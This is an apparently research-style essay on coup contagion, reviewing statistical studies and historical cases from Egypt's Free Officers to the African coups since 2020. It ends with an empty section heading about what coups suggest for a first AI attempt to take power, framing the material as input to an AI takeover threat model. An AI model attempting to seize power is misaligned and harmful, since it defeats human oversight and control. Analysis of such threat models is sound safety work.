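Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, did control for the time period, and found that across 18 Latin American countries in the twentieth century, a coup in one country made coups in its neighbours less likely. They suggested that leaders take nearby coups as a warning, so they watch potential plotters more closely and do more to keep their allies happy. Contagion is a side result in the article, which is mainly about whether open political competition ends a country's run of coups. Latin America may differ from Africa, but Miller and colleagues suspect that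 controlling for time explains the different result.

### Nearly 1.2 million estimates

Miller and colleagues wanted to test contagion across the whole world without letting the answer depend on one choice of model. They took 448 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 221 succeeded, from the Powell and Thyne list. For each country and year they worked out how exposed the country was to successful coups elsewhere:

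*E* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + …

Here *S*₁ is the number of recent successful coups in one foreign country, *w*₁ is that country's weight, and the sum runs over all foreign countries. The model estimates whether countries with a higher *E* are more likely to have a coup attempt, after allowing for region and year.

The weights express a guess about whose coups officers notice. The simplest guess is that they notice every coup in their own region and no others. The other six measures were:

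- countries that share a border or lie within 24 miles of each other across water
- all countries, with more weight for those whose capitals are closer
- military allies
- all countries, with more weight for bigger trading partners
- members of the same trade community, a cluster of countries that trade heavily with one another
- countries with the same official language.

Some preliminary models of regional contagion gave no evidence that a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere in the region more likely. All seven estimates were negative, though only one was statistically significant. Miller and colleagues also found no support for contagion when they looked at each decade and region separately, or at countries with features that might make them more receptive, such as a military regime or a coup in the past five years.

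Miller and colleagues then used extreme bounds analysis, in which researchers run a model for every combination of choices that reasonable people might dispute and look at the whole spread of estimates. They varied whether to control for income, economic growth, inequality, civil violence and several other things, and whether "recent" meant one, two, five or ten years. Fourteen of their sixteen choices had two options, one had three and one had four, so regional contagion alone required 2¹⁴ × 3 × 4 = 196,608 models.

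Of the nearly 1.2 million estimates across all seven measures, only 2.1% were positive and statistically significant. That is about what one would expect if coups had no effect on one another, because a test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result by chance about 2.5% of the time in each direction. For the measure weighted by trade, 80% of estimates were positive, which points towards contagion, but only about one in six was significant. One such result among seven measures is not surprising. Without the trade measure, the share of estimates that were positive and significant drops to 0.7%.

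The estimates all reuse the same few hundred coups, so they provide much less evidence than a million separate tests would. They do show that the lack of contagion doesn't depend on how one sets up the model. The main weakness of the earlier research was that its results did depend on this.

Some of the results suggest that a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere less likely. When Miller and colleagues predicted successful coups instead of attempts, 95.3% of the regional estimates were negative and 40.2% were significantly negative. Part of this could be because a country isn't counted among its own neighbours. Suppose one country in a region of ten has a coup every five years on average and the rest have one every 20 years. The coup-prone country's neighbours each have a 5% yearly risk. Each of the other countries has the coup-prone one among its neighbours, so the average risk around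 it is 6.7%. Because the country with the most coups has the lowest average risk around it, a model that compares countries within the region will tend to find a negative relationship even if none of them influences another. Some of the models control for each country's own recent coups, which should reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Miller and colleagues applied the same method to seven other kinds of event and found strong evidence that protests, strikes and transitions to democracy spread between countries, so the method can detect contagion where it exists. Democratic transitions are fairly rare, as coups are, yet the average estimate for their spread within a region was more than three times its standard error. Civil wars and revolutions seemed to spread only to nearby countries. The results for strikes also show how much Galton's problem can matter. Within regions,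 strikes seemed to spread when the models used a simple time trend, but the estimates turned negative when the models compared countries only within the same year.

### Why protests might spread and coups might not

Miller and colleagues had expected this difference because they think the usual ways political events spread work better for protesters than for officers. One of these is emulation, in which people copy something because others have made it respectable. Protesters can see themselves as part of an international movement for democracy. But hardly anyone admires coups for their own sake, and officers have little reason to treat a neighbouring army, which may well be a rival, as a model of good conduct.

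People can also learn how to do something by watching others do it. Protest organisers are often ordinary citizens with little experience, and they may get tactics from abroad or even direct help from foreign activists. Officers already know how to move troops, but they need to find out whether particular colleagues will join them, and they can't learn that from a coup in another country. Miller and colleagues also found little sign in their case research that coup leaders shared information with officers in neighbouring countries.

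Finally, mass movements need focal points, events such as a stolen election that show thousands of strangers when to act, while a small group of plotters can meet and agree on a date. A coup also needs many officers outside the plot to pick the same side within hours, which weakens this contrast. But those officers act on what they expect their own colleagues to do, and Miller and colleagues argue, following Singh, that these expectations come from the army's own history.

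The argument about learning leaves out what plotters can learn about the consequences of success. A foreign coup may reveal little about their chances of winning but a good deal about what happens to the winners. Donors may cut off aid, or they may come to terms with the new government within months. In the threshold model, this changes the value of success, *B*, rather than its probability. If coups abroad convince plotters that power will be worth 1.5 times as much as they had thought, those who would have needed a 50% chance of success need only 40%, so some who would have waited can go ahead. Officers could respond to foreign coups in this way without becoming any more competent.

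### Slow imitation

Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, another scholar of coups, think that statistical tests miss the way officers learn. They objected in *Are coups really contagious?* (Good Authority, 2021) that most tests look for imitators within three years or less, whereas officers may wait to see how a coup turns out. The Egyptian coup of 1952 probably inspired others in Iraq, Yemen and Libya, but these came six, ten and 17 years later. They repeated the argument in *Coup Contagion?* (allAfrica, December 2025), drawing on their study *Following the Free Officers*, which Ben Hammou had announced as forthcoming in *International Studies Review*.

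This is a fair criticism of many studies, but it applies less well to Miller and colleagues. Their longest window was ten years, which is long enough to link Iraq's coup to Egypt's but too short to link Libya's coup to Egypt's. A better objection is that their models treat all successful coups in a region alike, whether the leader became a hero across the continent or was soon forgotten. Powell and Ben Hammou say that other officers wanted to copy Egypt's coup only after Nasser had become famous for standing up to Britain and France.

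Averaging over all coups could easily hide the influence of a few famous ones. Suppose one successful coup in ten doubles the yearly risk of an attempt in other countries, from 4% to 8%, and the other nine have no effect. On average, a foreign coup would then raise the risk only from 4% to 4.4%. Researchers would need about 80,000 country-years, half with a recent foreign coup and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. There have been only slightly more than 12,000 since 1950. The study by Miller and colleagues is therefore good evidence against the claim that coups generally lead to more coups abroad, but it can't rule out that an occasional coup does.

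This defence of contagion is weak because almost any history would fit it. Once researchers know which coups took place, they can always find an earlier coup that might have inspired each one and allow whatever delay is needed. In a fair test, they would use newspapers and speeches from the time to rate how much officers abroad admired each coup, before counting the attempts that followed.

Coups may also raise or lower the risk elsewhere depending on how they end, which could leave the average unchanged. Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine that officers are less likely to follow when a coup fails and the plotters suffer harsh consequences. If half of all coups raised the risk elsewhere from 4% to 5% and the other half lowered it to 3%, the average would stay at 4%. Miller and colleagues examined failed coups separately and found they had little effect on attempts in other countries, which is some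 evidence against this. But they didn't distinguish failures that led to executions from those that ended in a pardon, or successes that other governments accepted from those they punished.

### The African coups since 2020

Much of the recent argument about contagion concerns Africa. In the twelve months from February 2021, there were six successful coups and three failed ones, all but one of them in Africa. Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, regards this as a coincidence among countries that were already prone to coups. The eight countries have had some of the highest numbers of attempts since 1950, and six of them had had another attempt within the previous ten years, so their officers did not need to look abroad for examples. West African plotters told Singh in interviews that they knew about coups in other countries but didn't consider them relevant to their own plans.

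A cluster of coup attempts could plausibly be a coincidence. According to Singh, the world has averaged 3.7 coup attempts a year over the last three decades. If attempts occurred independently at that rate, the chance of nine or more in a particular year would be only 1.4%, but the chance of at least one such year in 30 would be about a third. It would be higher still if the twelve months could begin on any date, as they do here.

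The coups that followed are harder to attribute to chance. By December 2025, Powell and Ben Hammou had counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020. Sub-Saharan Africa had only about ten in the two decades before that. This estimate is based on the total for 2000 to 2022 in *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries* (Osaki and Shoji, 2025), which comes from Albrecht and colleagues' list. At the earlier rate, one would expect about three in six years. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, chance would produce such a large increase less than 1% of the time. So the risk of a successful coup in Africa very probably rose, although this could be because conditions got worse in several countries at once.

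*Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023), written by Powell, Chris Faulkner and Jaclyn Johnson and published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, compares a wave of coups to an epidemic of a disease that isn't contagious. Cancer can become more common in a town because everyone there breathes the same air, and coups may similarly cluster in countries that share the same conditions. Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan are all very poor and have had coups before. But they were also poor when Africa had hardly any coups, so poverty can't explain why the wave began when it did.

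Growing insurgencies are a better candidate, because they have spread across borders in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Ben Hammou himself sees them as a major cause of the failed coup in Niger on 29 August 2026. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), he reports that those involved included soldiers from the south-west, where Islamic State's local branch had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. The year before, soldiers at another garrison had mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. He sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso. Coups in all three countries in the same year would look like contagion even if soldiers in each were angry only about their own war.

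Singh also doubts that insurgency explains the wave. By his account, insurgent violence in the Sahel was deadliest in 2015, yet the region had only one coup attempt between then and the Malian coup of 2020. He thinks only one of the coups in 2021 and early 2022, Burkina Faso's, clearly grew out of soldiers' complaints about how the government was fighting insurgents.

Singh and his critics agree that foreign governments and international organisations have become less willing to punish coups. Powell and Ben Hammou believe that plotters have noticed. The African Union took no serious action after Zimbabwe's coup in 2017, and coup leaders in Chad and Gabon have since won elections that the Union's rules forbade them to contest. Plotters have much more to gain from a coup if they can expect to stay in power for years. Ben Hammou reported in a November 2024 post that soldiers held power for a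 median of 22 days after coups between 2002 and 2020, compared with more than 1,000 days after coups since 2021.

Whether this counts as contagion depends partly on the definition. Miller and colleagues would say that all these countries share an international environment in which penalties are weak. But officers may learn that penalties are weak by watching what happens after a particular coup, in which case that coup has changed the probability of the next one. Either way, plotters learn what to expect if they win. Powell and Ben Hammou said in their Good Authority article that the plotters of 2021 were probably not learning tactics from one another.

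### What governments learn

Incumbents also watch foreign coups, and they often react quickly. Within a day of the August 2023 coup in Gabon, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon reshuffled senior defence officials. After the 2017 coup against Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda announced a pay rise for his soldiers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article gives both examples, along with Rwanda's retirement of twelve generals and hundreds of other soldiers on the day of the Gabon coup. It is doubtful that the Rwandan retirements were a response to the coup, since the government could hardly have arranged so many in a few hours and had already begun to shake up the army that summer.

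Powell and Curtis Bell looked for a more general pattern in *Will Turkey's coup attempt prompt others nearby?* (Good Authority, 2016). They examined cases in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2012 in which leaders justified arrests or purges by claiming to have uncovered a plot, usually without presenting any evidence. After three months without a coup attempt in the region, there were on average 1.43 such cases in the next three months. After a single attempt the figure was almost the same, 1.38, but after three or more it was 1.91, about a third higher than after none. These figures are probably predictions from a statistical model rather than simple averages, because the study found fewer than 250 cases in 53 years, or about 1.2 every three months, which is below all three figures.

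In the five weeks after a successful coup in Madagascar in March 2009, governments in Cameroon, Togo, Lesotho, Guinea, Ethiopia and Kenya announced that they had foiled plots. Nobody in sub-Saharan Africa had made a similar accusation in the previous six months. But Galton's problem affects arrests as well. Many officers are probably unhappy during a period with three coup attempts in three months, so governments may have found more plots because more existed.

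Governments also copy each other's slower defences. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, argue that rulers can't afford to discover by trial and error how much to divide their armed forces. Too little division may leave them open to a coup, and too much weakens the army against other enemies. They measure the division with the effective number of military organisations,

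*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is one organisation's share of the country's ground forces. A country with a single army scores 1. If a separate guard has 20% of the troops, the score is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5, and two equal forces give a score of 2.

Böhmelt and colleagues used data on 145 countries from 1976 to 2005 to test whether a country's score follows the scores of similar countries. They accounted for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in a given year. Countries that had experienced a coup attempt followed others that had, especially those whose latest attempt was about as recent as their own. The study found no clear evidence that non-democracies followed other non-democracies. About 74% of a country's score carries over from one year to the next, so a lasting change among its peers eventually has nearly four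 times its first-year effect.

This shows that governments react to each other's defences, but not necessarily to their coups. Miller and colleagues used the same measure to test whether they react to coups as well. If an extra 10% of the countries in a region had a coup each year, the effective number of military organisations in the others rose by about 0.1, or a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect was clearest over five years. Leaders therefore seem to respond to nearby coups, though modestly.

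However, they found no sign that this response prevented coups. In their data, countries with more military organisations did not have fewer attempted or successful coups, which conflicts with Powell's 2012 finding that counterbalancing deterred coups. They also repeated their main tests on countries that had not changed their number of organisations in the past two years. If new rival forces had been stopping coups from spreading, contagion should have appeared in these countries, but the results were the same.

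That is good evidence about counterbalancing but not about a frightened ruler's other options. Building a rival force takes time and may provoke the army into the coup the ruler fears. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats this danger as the main obstacle to counterbalancing. A ruler can arrest a colonel, transfer a battalion or raise soldiers' pay much faster, and none of these measures would show up in a count of military organisations.

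### When both sides learn

If plotters and governments both react to foreign coups, their reactions could cancel out. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a serious plot in an ordinary year, and its government uncovers 60% of plots before anyone acts. The chance of a coup attempt is then 10% × 0.4, or 4%. After a coup next door, more officers start plotting, which raises the chance of a serious plot to 12.5%, but the nervous government now uncovers 68% of plots. The chance of an attempt is 12.5% × 0.32, which is still 4%. If the government uncovers 72%, the chance falls to 3.5%, and coups will seem to prevent coups nearby, as Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found in Latin America.

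A coup may also make citizens of neighbouring countries more hostile to coups, which might make plotters there hesitate. Osaki and Shoji studied a survey that was under way in Mali and Liberia when soldiers took power in neighbouring Guinea on 23 December 2008. The 701 people interviewed in the nine days after the coup began were more supportive of democracy than the 1,197 interviewed in the nine days before it. But the effect may not last, and soldiers' opinions probably matter more than the public's. Over a longer period, opinion in some countries has moved the other way. In surveys cited by Powell and Ben Hammou, support for army rule in Benin rose from less than 11% in 2013 to about a third by 2025.

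Learning by both plotters and governments could explain why Miller and colleagues found no contagion, but it would take quite a coincidence. Their reactions would have to be about equally strong on average, and stay that way across regions and decades. It is simpler to suppose that both reactions are usually small. Counting coup attempts can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that the number stays the same.

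They do make different predictions about plots. In the example, the chance that the government uncovers a plot rises from 6% to 8.5% after a coup next door, whereas it would stay at 6% if nobody reacted. The increase in arrests that Bell and Powell found fits the first prediction, but arrests would also increase if plotters ignored foreign coups and governments invented more plots. Researchers would need to know which arrested officers had really been plotting. Court records might help, as might archives that open after a regime falls, when officials no longer have a reason to keep up an invented charge.

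Another test would focus on governments that can't respond, for instance because the leader has little control over the army and can't risk dismissing anyone. If foreign coups encourage plotters, attempts should increase in those countries even if they don't elsewhere.

Researchers could also interview plotters. Singh's interviews suggest that foreign coups have little influence on them, but he spoke to officers who had launched coup attempts. His sample would miss plotters who were encouraged by a coup abroad but imprisoned before they could act. A better sample would include people whose plots the government uncovered.

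Existing datasets are a poor guide to who plots coups. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou and colleagues checked how well datasets that rely heavily on international news sources, such as the New York Times, cover Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They judged the records of successful and failed coups largely adequate, but concluded that anyone studying plots would need a much wider range of sources, including regional ones.

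## What plotters have taken from foreign coups, and whether it helped

Officers who see a coup abroad may attempt coups more often without getting any better at them, so a rise in attempts would not show that they had learned how to succeed. A foreign precedent is an earlier coup in another country that plotters or governments know about. Plotters can learn four things from one: technique (how to carry out a coup), feasibility (that people like them can succeed), rewards (such as how long the winners keep power and how admired they become), and foreign reactions (such as whether other states cut off aid).

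Of these, only technique makes plotters more skilful. A lesson about feasibility improves their judgment if it brings their estimate of their chances closer to the truth, and harms it if it makes them overconfident. Rewards and mild foreign reactions make power more attractive, so plotters will accept lower odds of success. If the minimum odds they accept fall from 75% to 60%, more plots will go ahead, but plotters whose odds rise gradually will launch as soon as they reach 60%, and so win 60% of the time instead of 75%.

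| Lesson | What it changes | Number of attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Real odds improve | Rises | Unchanged if odds rise gradually, usually higher if they jump |
| Feasibility | Plotters' estimate of their odds rises | Rises | Falls, unless other officers also become readier to join |
| Rewards | Winning is worth more | Rises | Falls |
| Mild foreign reactions | Winning is worth more | Rises | Falls |

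All four lessons increase the number of attempts. A higher success rate would be some evidence that plotters had learned technique, but weaker governments or better-placed plotters could also explain it.

### The Free Officers

In July 1952 the Free Officers, a group of nationalist officers mostly of junior and middle rank, overthrew King Farouk of Egypt. General Naguib was their official leader, but Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* describes Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser as the real one. They later abolished the monarchy and ended British influence in Egypt. Similar groups took power in Iraq in 1958, Yemen in 1962, and Libya and Sudan in 1969.

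Powell and Ben Hammou argue in an allAfrica article that officers elsewhere waited until the rewards looked worth the risk and they had the means to act. In 1952 the rewards were not obvious, even to officers in countries much like Egypt. They became obvious as Nasser turned into a hero across the region, especially after the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt and then had to withdraw. Plots against the region's monarchies multiplied after that.

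The delay fits a lesson about rewards better than one about technique or feasibility, though a plot can also take years to build. Anyone who wanted to copy the Egyptians' technique, or who needed proof that colonels could topple a king, had all the information in 1952. Nasser became famous in 1956, and the first successful copy came two years later. The last two coups fit less well because they came in 1969, two years after Israel had defeated Egypt in the Six-Day War and badly damaged Nasser's prestige. Powell and Ben Hammou could reply that the Libyan and Sudanese officers had wanted to act for years and only then had the chance, but that reply would fit almost any delay.

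The coups had little in common as operations, and in each country the plotters used an opportunity they could not have learned about by studying Cairo in 1952. In Iraq the government created the opening by ordering troops to Jordan on a route that took them past Baghdad. The Egyptian officers had let Farouk sail into exile, whereas the Iraqis killed their king. In Yemen the ruler escaped, and a civil war followed that lasted until 1970. Libya's king was abroad when Gaddafi's group acted. Sudan had no king, and its officers overthrew an elected civilian government.

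Plotters elsewhere did adopt the name, the nationalist programme and the practice of organising in secret networks of officers below the top ranks. The last is a technique of a kind. Naguib's role as figurehead is another that they could have copied, since a general at the front may persuade undecided colleagues who would not follow a colonel. But middle-ranking officers can work out for themselves that they need a general, so a senior figurehead in a later coup would not prove that the plotters got the idea from Egypt.

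Four successful copies are weak evidence that imitation works, because people remember them for their success. Between 1955 and 1969 the governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several conspiracies by would-be Free Officers. Powell and Ben Hammou think that these governments were better prepared, and that the United States and Britain did much to support them. Officers in Amman had watched the same Egyptian coup as officers in Baghdad, so the difference in their results must have come mostly from conditions at home.

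Some of the foiled plots may never have existed. In their Good Authority article, Powell and Ben Hammou say that after 1952 the Jordanian authorities arrested people for coup plotting on charges that may have been made up. Other plots may be missing from the record, and Ben Hammou et al. warn that apparent differences between countries can reflect how Western scholars study them. The Jordanian and Saudi cases show that Egypt's example did not guarantee success, but the evidence is too uncertain to calculate a reliable success rate for imitators.

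### Old comrades and foreign patrons

Coup techniques might pass more easily between people who know each other. In 1970 the South African writer Ruth First argued that coups spread through an old-boy network of soldiers who had served in the same colonial armies. The scholar Onyeonoro Kamanu pointed to Sandhurst, the British military academy, where officers from several former colonies had trained together and formed a bond.

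This is plausible, but men who trained together also learned the same things from their instructors and went home to similar new states, so they might have launched similar coups even if they ignored one another. If such networks were strong, one would also expect coups to spread between countries that share an official language, as most former British colonies do, but Miller and colleagues found no support for that.

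Foreign governments can also sponsor plots directly. Gaddafi was rumoured to be behind dozens. But money, weapons and a safe base improve a plotter's chances without making him more competent, so the success of a sponsored coup is not evidence that the plotter learned from other coups.

Burkina Faso's 1983 coup, which brought Thomas Sankara to power, is a popular example of imitation. Good Authority reports that some experts trace it to Jerry Rawlings's coup in neighbouring Ghana at the end of 1981. Both were coups from below, and they came less than two years apart. But Burkina Faso also had coups in 1980 and 1982, which its officers had seen much more closely. Without testimony from the plotters about what they took from Ghana, the case only suggests imitation.

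### The March on Rome, copied in Munich

The evidence of imitation is much better for Adolf Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in November 1923. A year earlier, Benito Mussolini had become prime minister of Italy after the March on Rome, when thousands of his Fascist followers converged on the capital. According to Ramapo College's *The Beer Hall Putsch*, Hitler and his officials planned a similar event in October 1923. New York Journal of Books' *1923*, a review of a history by Mark Jones, adds Lenin's seizure of power in 1917 as a second model. Hitler led a party and held no post in the state, so his putsch falls outside the usual definition of a coup attempt, but like a coup plotter, he needed soldiers and police to change sides.

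Hitler later said he had learned from Italy that a takeover was feasible. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975) quotes him saying in 1940 that the mere fact that such a thing could be attempted and could succeed "gave us impetus". He said this 17 years after the putsch, when Mussolini was his ally, so he may have exaggerated Italy's influence.

The March on Rome was a misleading example because Mussolini had already won much of the contest for power before it began. According to OUPblog, the Fascists already controlled many provinces of northern and central Italy in all but name. Italo Balbo, a Fascist leader, boasted early in 1922 that the prefect, the government's representative in the province, obeyed him. Just before the March, Fascists occupied public buildings in much of the country and met little opposition. The government then gave way without a battle. A foreign observer could easily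 overlook the two years of local conquest that made the March work.

Hitler had no comparable hold on Germany. He depended on three right-wing leaders, Gustav von Kahr, Otto von Lossow and Hans von Seisser, who between them commanded the Bavarian army and police. His men surrounded the beer hall where Kahr was speaking and took the three hostage. The three leaders soon announced that they would join him, but they broke that promise. Origins' *Hitler’s Beer Hall Putsch and Weimar’s Resolve* describes Kahr as central to the response that crushed the putsch.

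Hitler's problems included haste as well as imitation. He had planned to act on 11 November, but The Nation (2024) reports that he moved the date forward when he learned that Kahr, Lossow and Seisser were going to announce their own coup on the 8th. Haste can be expected to lower a plot's chances, but three more days would probably not have given him control of the Bavarian army, which was what he most lacked.

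### Why people copy success into unlike settings

In *Making Waves*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland attributes such mistakes to heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use when information is scarce. Weyland, who studied revolutions and protest movements, not coups, emphasises two of them. The availability heuristic leads people to give too much weight to vivid events that come easily to mind, such as the fall of a king next door. The representativeness heuristic leads them to overrate similarities and draw firm conclusions from very few cases, so they decide that what worked next door will work at home.

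Suppose an officer thinks a coup in his country has a 30% chance of success, and is as confident in that estimate as if he had seen three of ten comparable coups succeed. If he then hears of one more success in a comparable country, his estimate should rise to four in eleven, or 36%. If the country is only loosely similar and the case deserves half the weight, his estimate should rise to 33%. But if he gives this one striking case as much weight as the other ten together, his estimate will rise to 65%. If he needs a 60% chance before acting, this mistake will lead him to launch a coup.

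Uneven news coverage makes this worse. If half of all coups succeed, and an officer hears about every success but only half of the failures, two-thirds of the coups he hears about will have succeeded. He could reason correctly from what he knows and still be overconfident.

The European revolutions of 1848 are Weyland's main example. King Louis Philippe of France fell on 24 February, and protests reached Baden by the 27th, Vienna by 13 March and Berlin by the 18th. People inferred from his fall that their own rulers were just as weak. But the rulers of central and eastern Europe still controlled their armies, and they used them to crush the protests and take back most of their early concessions. In *The Arab Spring* (2012), Weyland argues that people in many countries drew similarly rash conclusions from the fall of Tunisia's dictator.

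Lenin's success in 1917 misled people in another way. Many Marxists had thought Russia was not ready for a communist revolution, but Lenin went ahead anyway. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Kurt Weyland Distinguishes Between Fascism and Authoritarianism* (2021), Weyland says that radicals in countries as different as Hungary, Germany and Brazil concluded they could do the same, and that all of them failed sooner or later. An unlikely success shows that a revolution is possible but gives little reason to think another is probable, particularly where the authorities also know about the first. Weyland adds that the Russian example inspired fairly small groups but frightened much larger and more powerful ones. In Germany, even the Social Democrats allied themselves with the old military to put down the risings.

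Weyland also compares how fast waves of revolution and democratisation spread and how much they changed countries, measured on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. The 1848 wave took about 0.1 years to reach a typical country and moved it a little over one point towards democracy. The wave after the Russian revolutions took about 1.3 years and brought four points, and the South American wave that began in the 1970s took about five years and brought 11. Weyland thinks later waves were slower and more successful because people had begun to follow the leaders of parties and unions, who were better informed and waited for good conditions. But the pattern rests on very few waves, and the 1830 wave does not fit it. It was slower than the 1848 wave, at 0.4 years, but brought only 0.4 points, though Weyland thinks the scale understates the progress in Belgium.

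It is unclear which of these groups coup plotters resemble. Like the rebels of 1848, they form small, secretive circles that cannot consult widely. But they are also professionals who know their own army, and most of those who copied Egypt waited years. Rash imitators may have been common too, but the police would tend to catch them early, which would leave the patient ones over-represented in the history books.

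### Handbooks

*Technique du coup d'état*, published in Paris in 1931 by the Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte, is one of two well-known books that tried to extract a technique from many countries' coups. Malaparte argued that capturing or defending a modern state is a technical problem, which a small trained group can solve whatever the political conditions. His main example was Petrograd in 1917, where he credited Leon Trotsky's tactics rather than Lenin's political strategy. Trotsky ridiculed the idea in a 1932 speech.

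Weyland's history of Lenin's imitators is good evidence against Malaparte's claim that conditions hardly matter. If he were right, at least a few of the many groups that tried to repeat the Russian revolution should have won and stayed in power. Their failures could be blamed on a lack of Trotsky's technique, but any failure could be explained that way afterwards.

In his 1968 handbook, Edward Luttwak made the more modest claim that coups work only where few people take part in politics, foreign powers have limited influence, and power has a single centre that plotters can seize. On this view, technique helps only in countries that are already vulnerable. His condition about foreign influence fits the Free Officers fairly well, since Britain and the United States were helping to protect the Jordanian and Saudi monarchies.

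There is no sign that published advice made plotters more successful. On Marshall's list of coups in sub-Saharan Africa, the success rate fell from about 53% in the years up to 1969 to 36% in 1970–2005. This is a weak test, because nobody knows which plotters had read Luttwak, and governments could read him too. General handbooks are also of limited use to plotters because they leave out the facts that decide a particular coup, such as which colonel will obey which general.

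### Africa since 2020

If plotters had recently become better at learning from abroad, it should show in Africa. The continent had 11 successful coups between 2020 and December 2025: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Powell and Ben Hammou count five failed coups in the same period, which gives a success rate of 69%.

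The run of 11 successes in 16 attempts is weak evidence of improvement. If each attempt had an even chance of success, there would be about a 10% chance of at least 11 successes. Including the failed attempt in Niger in August 2026 makes the record 11 out of 17 and raises that probability to 17%. If the list has missed two more failures, the success rate falls to 58%, and the probability of a result at least that good at even odds rises to about a third. Even if the true success rate had risen from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 85 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take nearly 30 years at the recent pace.

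Two of the 11 successes were also unusual. In Chad, President Idriss Déby had just died of battlefield wounds, so the military council that installed his son had no incumbent to overthrow. In Guinea-Bissau, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced the coup himself, days after a disputed election. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, says that the opposition and observers suspected him of arranging it to avoid defeat, which he has always denied. If he did, it began as a self-coup and does not belong on the list. Even then, he seems to have lost control of it, since the junta began purging his associates in October 2026, after he said he would return and run for president.

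Many of the other plotters were well placed from the start. Singh notes that the officers behind the 2021 coups in Chad, Mali and Sudan already belonged to the power structure. If political insiders led three-quarters of the 16 attempts and combat officers led the rest, Albrecht and colleagues' long-run rates for the two groups would predict about ten successes even if the plotters had learned nothing.

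Plotters may also have learned from earlier coups in their own country rather than from foreign ones. Assimi Goïta, who took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, did not need a foreign example the second time. The officers who carried out Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022 had seen the first in their own capital eight months earlier.

#### Foreign penalties

Powell and Ben Hammou think African plotters have learned mainly about rewards and foreign reactions. In their Good Authority article, they suggest that Sudan's General Burhan, who seized power in October 2021, may have had Egypt in mind. General Sisi had removed an elected president there in 2013 and suffered no lasting penalty, and the US Secretary of State had described the army as restoring democracy. They infer this link from the circumstances and cite no statement by Burhan.

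The African Union's rules are meant to remove the rewards of a coup by suspending the country and barring coup leaders from the elections that follow. Dersso and Shewadeg (2025) argue in *Coup d’état continues to surge* that the Union has restored those rewards by not enforcing the election ban. It never suspended Chad, and did nothing when Mahamat Déby ran for president in 2024. It did suspend Gabon, but lifted the suspension after the coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, won the election of April 2025 with about 90% of the vote.

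By contrast, ISS's *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* says that regional bodies have punished every coup except Chad's. This is compatible with Dersso and Shewadeg's account, because ISS is describing the first response and they are describing what happens to the winners later. Suspension also does a junta little economic or military harm because, as Singh points out, membership of the Union brings mainly diplomatic benefits.

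The timing makes it doubtful that the Union's leniency began the wave. Mali's coup of August 2020 came before the exception for Chad and long before Gabon's election. Zimbabwe in 2017 is an earlier example of leniency. But in the year to February 2022 the Union suspended four countries, a record, and coups still followed in Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. By late December 2025, seven of the eight countries it had suspended were still suspended. An officer who looked at the whole record would conclude that the Union would probably suspend his country, but that he could stay in power.

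Recent juntas behave as if they had drawn that conclusion. Guinea-Bissau's rulers promised a one-year transition and then postponed the elections indefinitely, and Niger's have extended military rule to at least 2030. If they had learned from Gabon that quick elections win acceptance, we would expect them to be hurrying to hold some.

Singh describes one skill that plotters may have learned from foreign reactions to coups, which is telling foreign governments what they want to hear. Successful plotters since the Cold War have been three times as likely as earlier ones to deny that their takeover was a coup, twice as likely to justify it by democratic values, and 45% more likely to promise to rule only temporarily. Such statements may help them keep power, but have little bearing on whether they can seize it.

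#### Public support

Plotters may also have learned that the public will welcome them. Powell and Ben Hammou point to cheering crowds in Niger and Gabon, and to a 2024 survey in Madagascar in which more than 60% of respondents said the army could remove leaders who abuse their power. Burkina Faso's Ibrahim Traoré and Mali's Goïta are popular well beyond their own countries for standing up to France, much as Nasser was for standing up to Britain.

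Soldiers who see a crowd celebrating a coup abroad may expect less resistance to one at home and be readier to join, which would improve its actual odds. This is the most promising way to reconcile a foreign lesson with a high success rate, because a larger reward alone should tempt plotters to accept worse odds and so lower the rate.

A simpler explanation for the same facts, though, is that people may support coups because they are tired of their own governments. allAfrica's *Coups in Africa* finds that disappointment with elected governments gave officers a more favourable setting for coups. In Mali, Guinea and Gabon, many people believed that their leaders had rigged elections or broken term limits, and officers could see the anger in their own streets. To show that foreign crowds also mattered, researchers would need surveys of soldiers, or at least evidence that support for army rule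 jumped soon after a popular coup in a neighbouring country.

Public support is also a poor guide to what happens later. Ben Hammou, writing in allAfrica about Niger's failed coup of August 2026, notes that it can fade when new rulers do not deliver results. Niger's junta had blamed the previous government for failing to contain the insurgency, and by 2025 the yearly death toll was approaching 2,000. Officers who watched the public welcome the junta in 2023 could not tell from this how its own soldiers would feel about it three years later.

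## What the coup record suggests about a first AI attempt to take power

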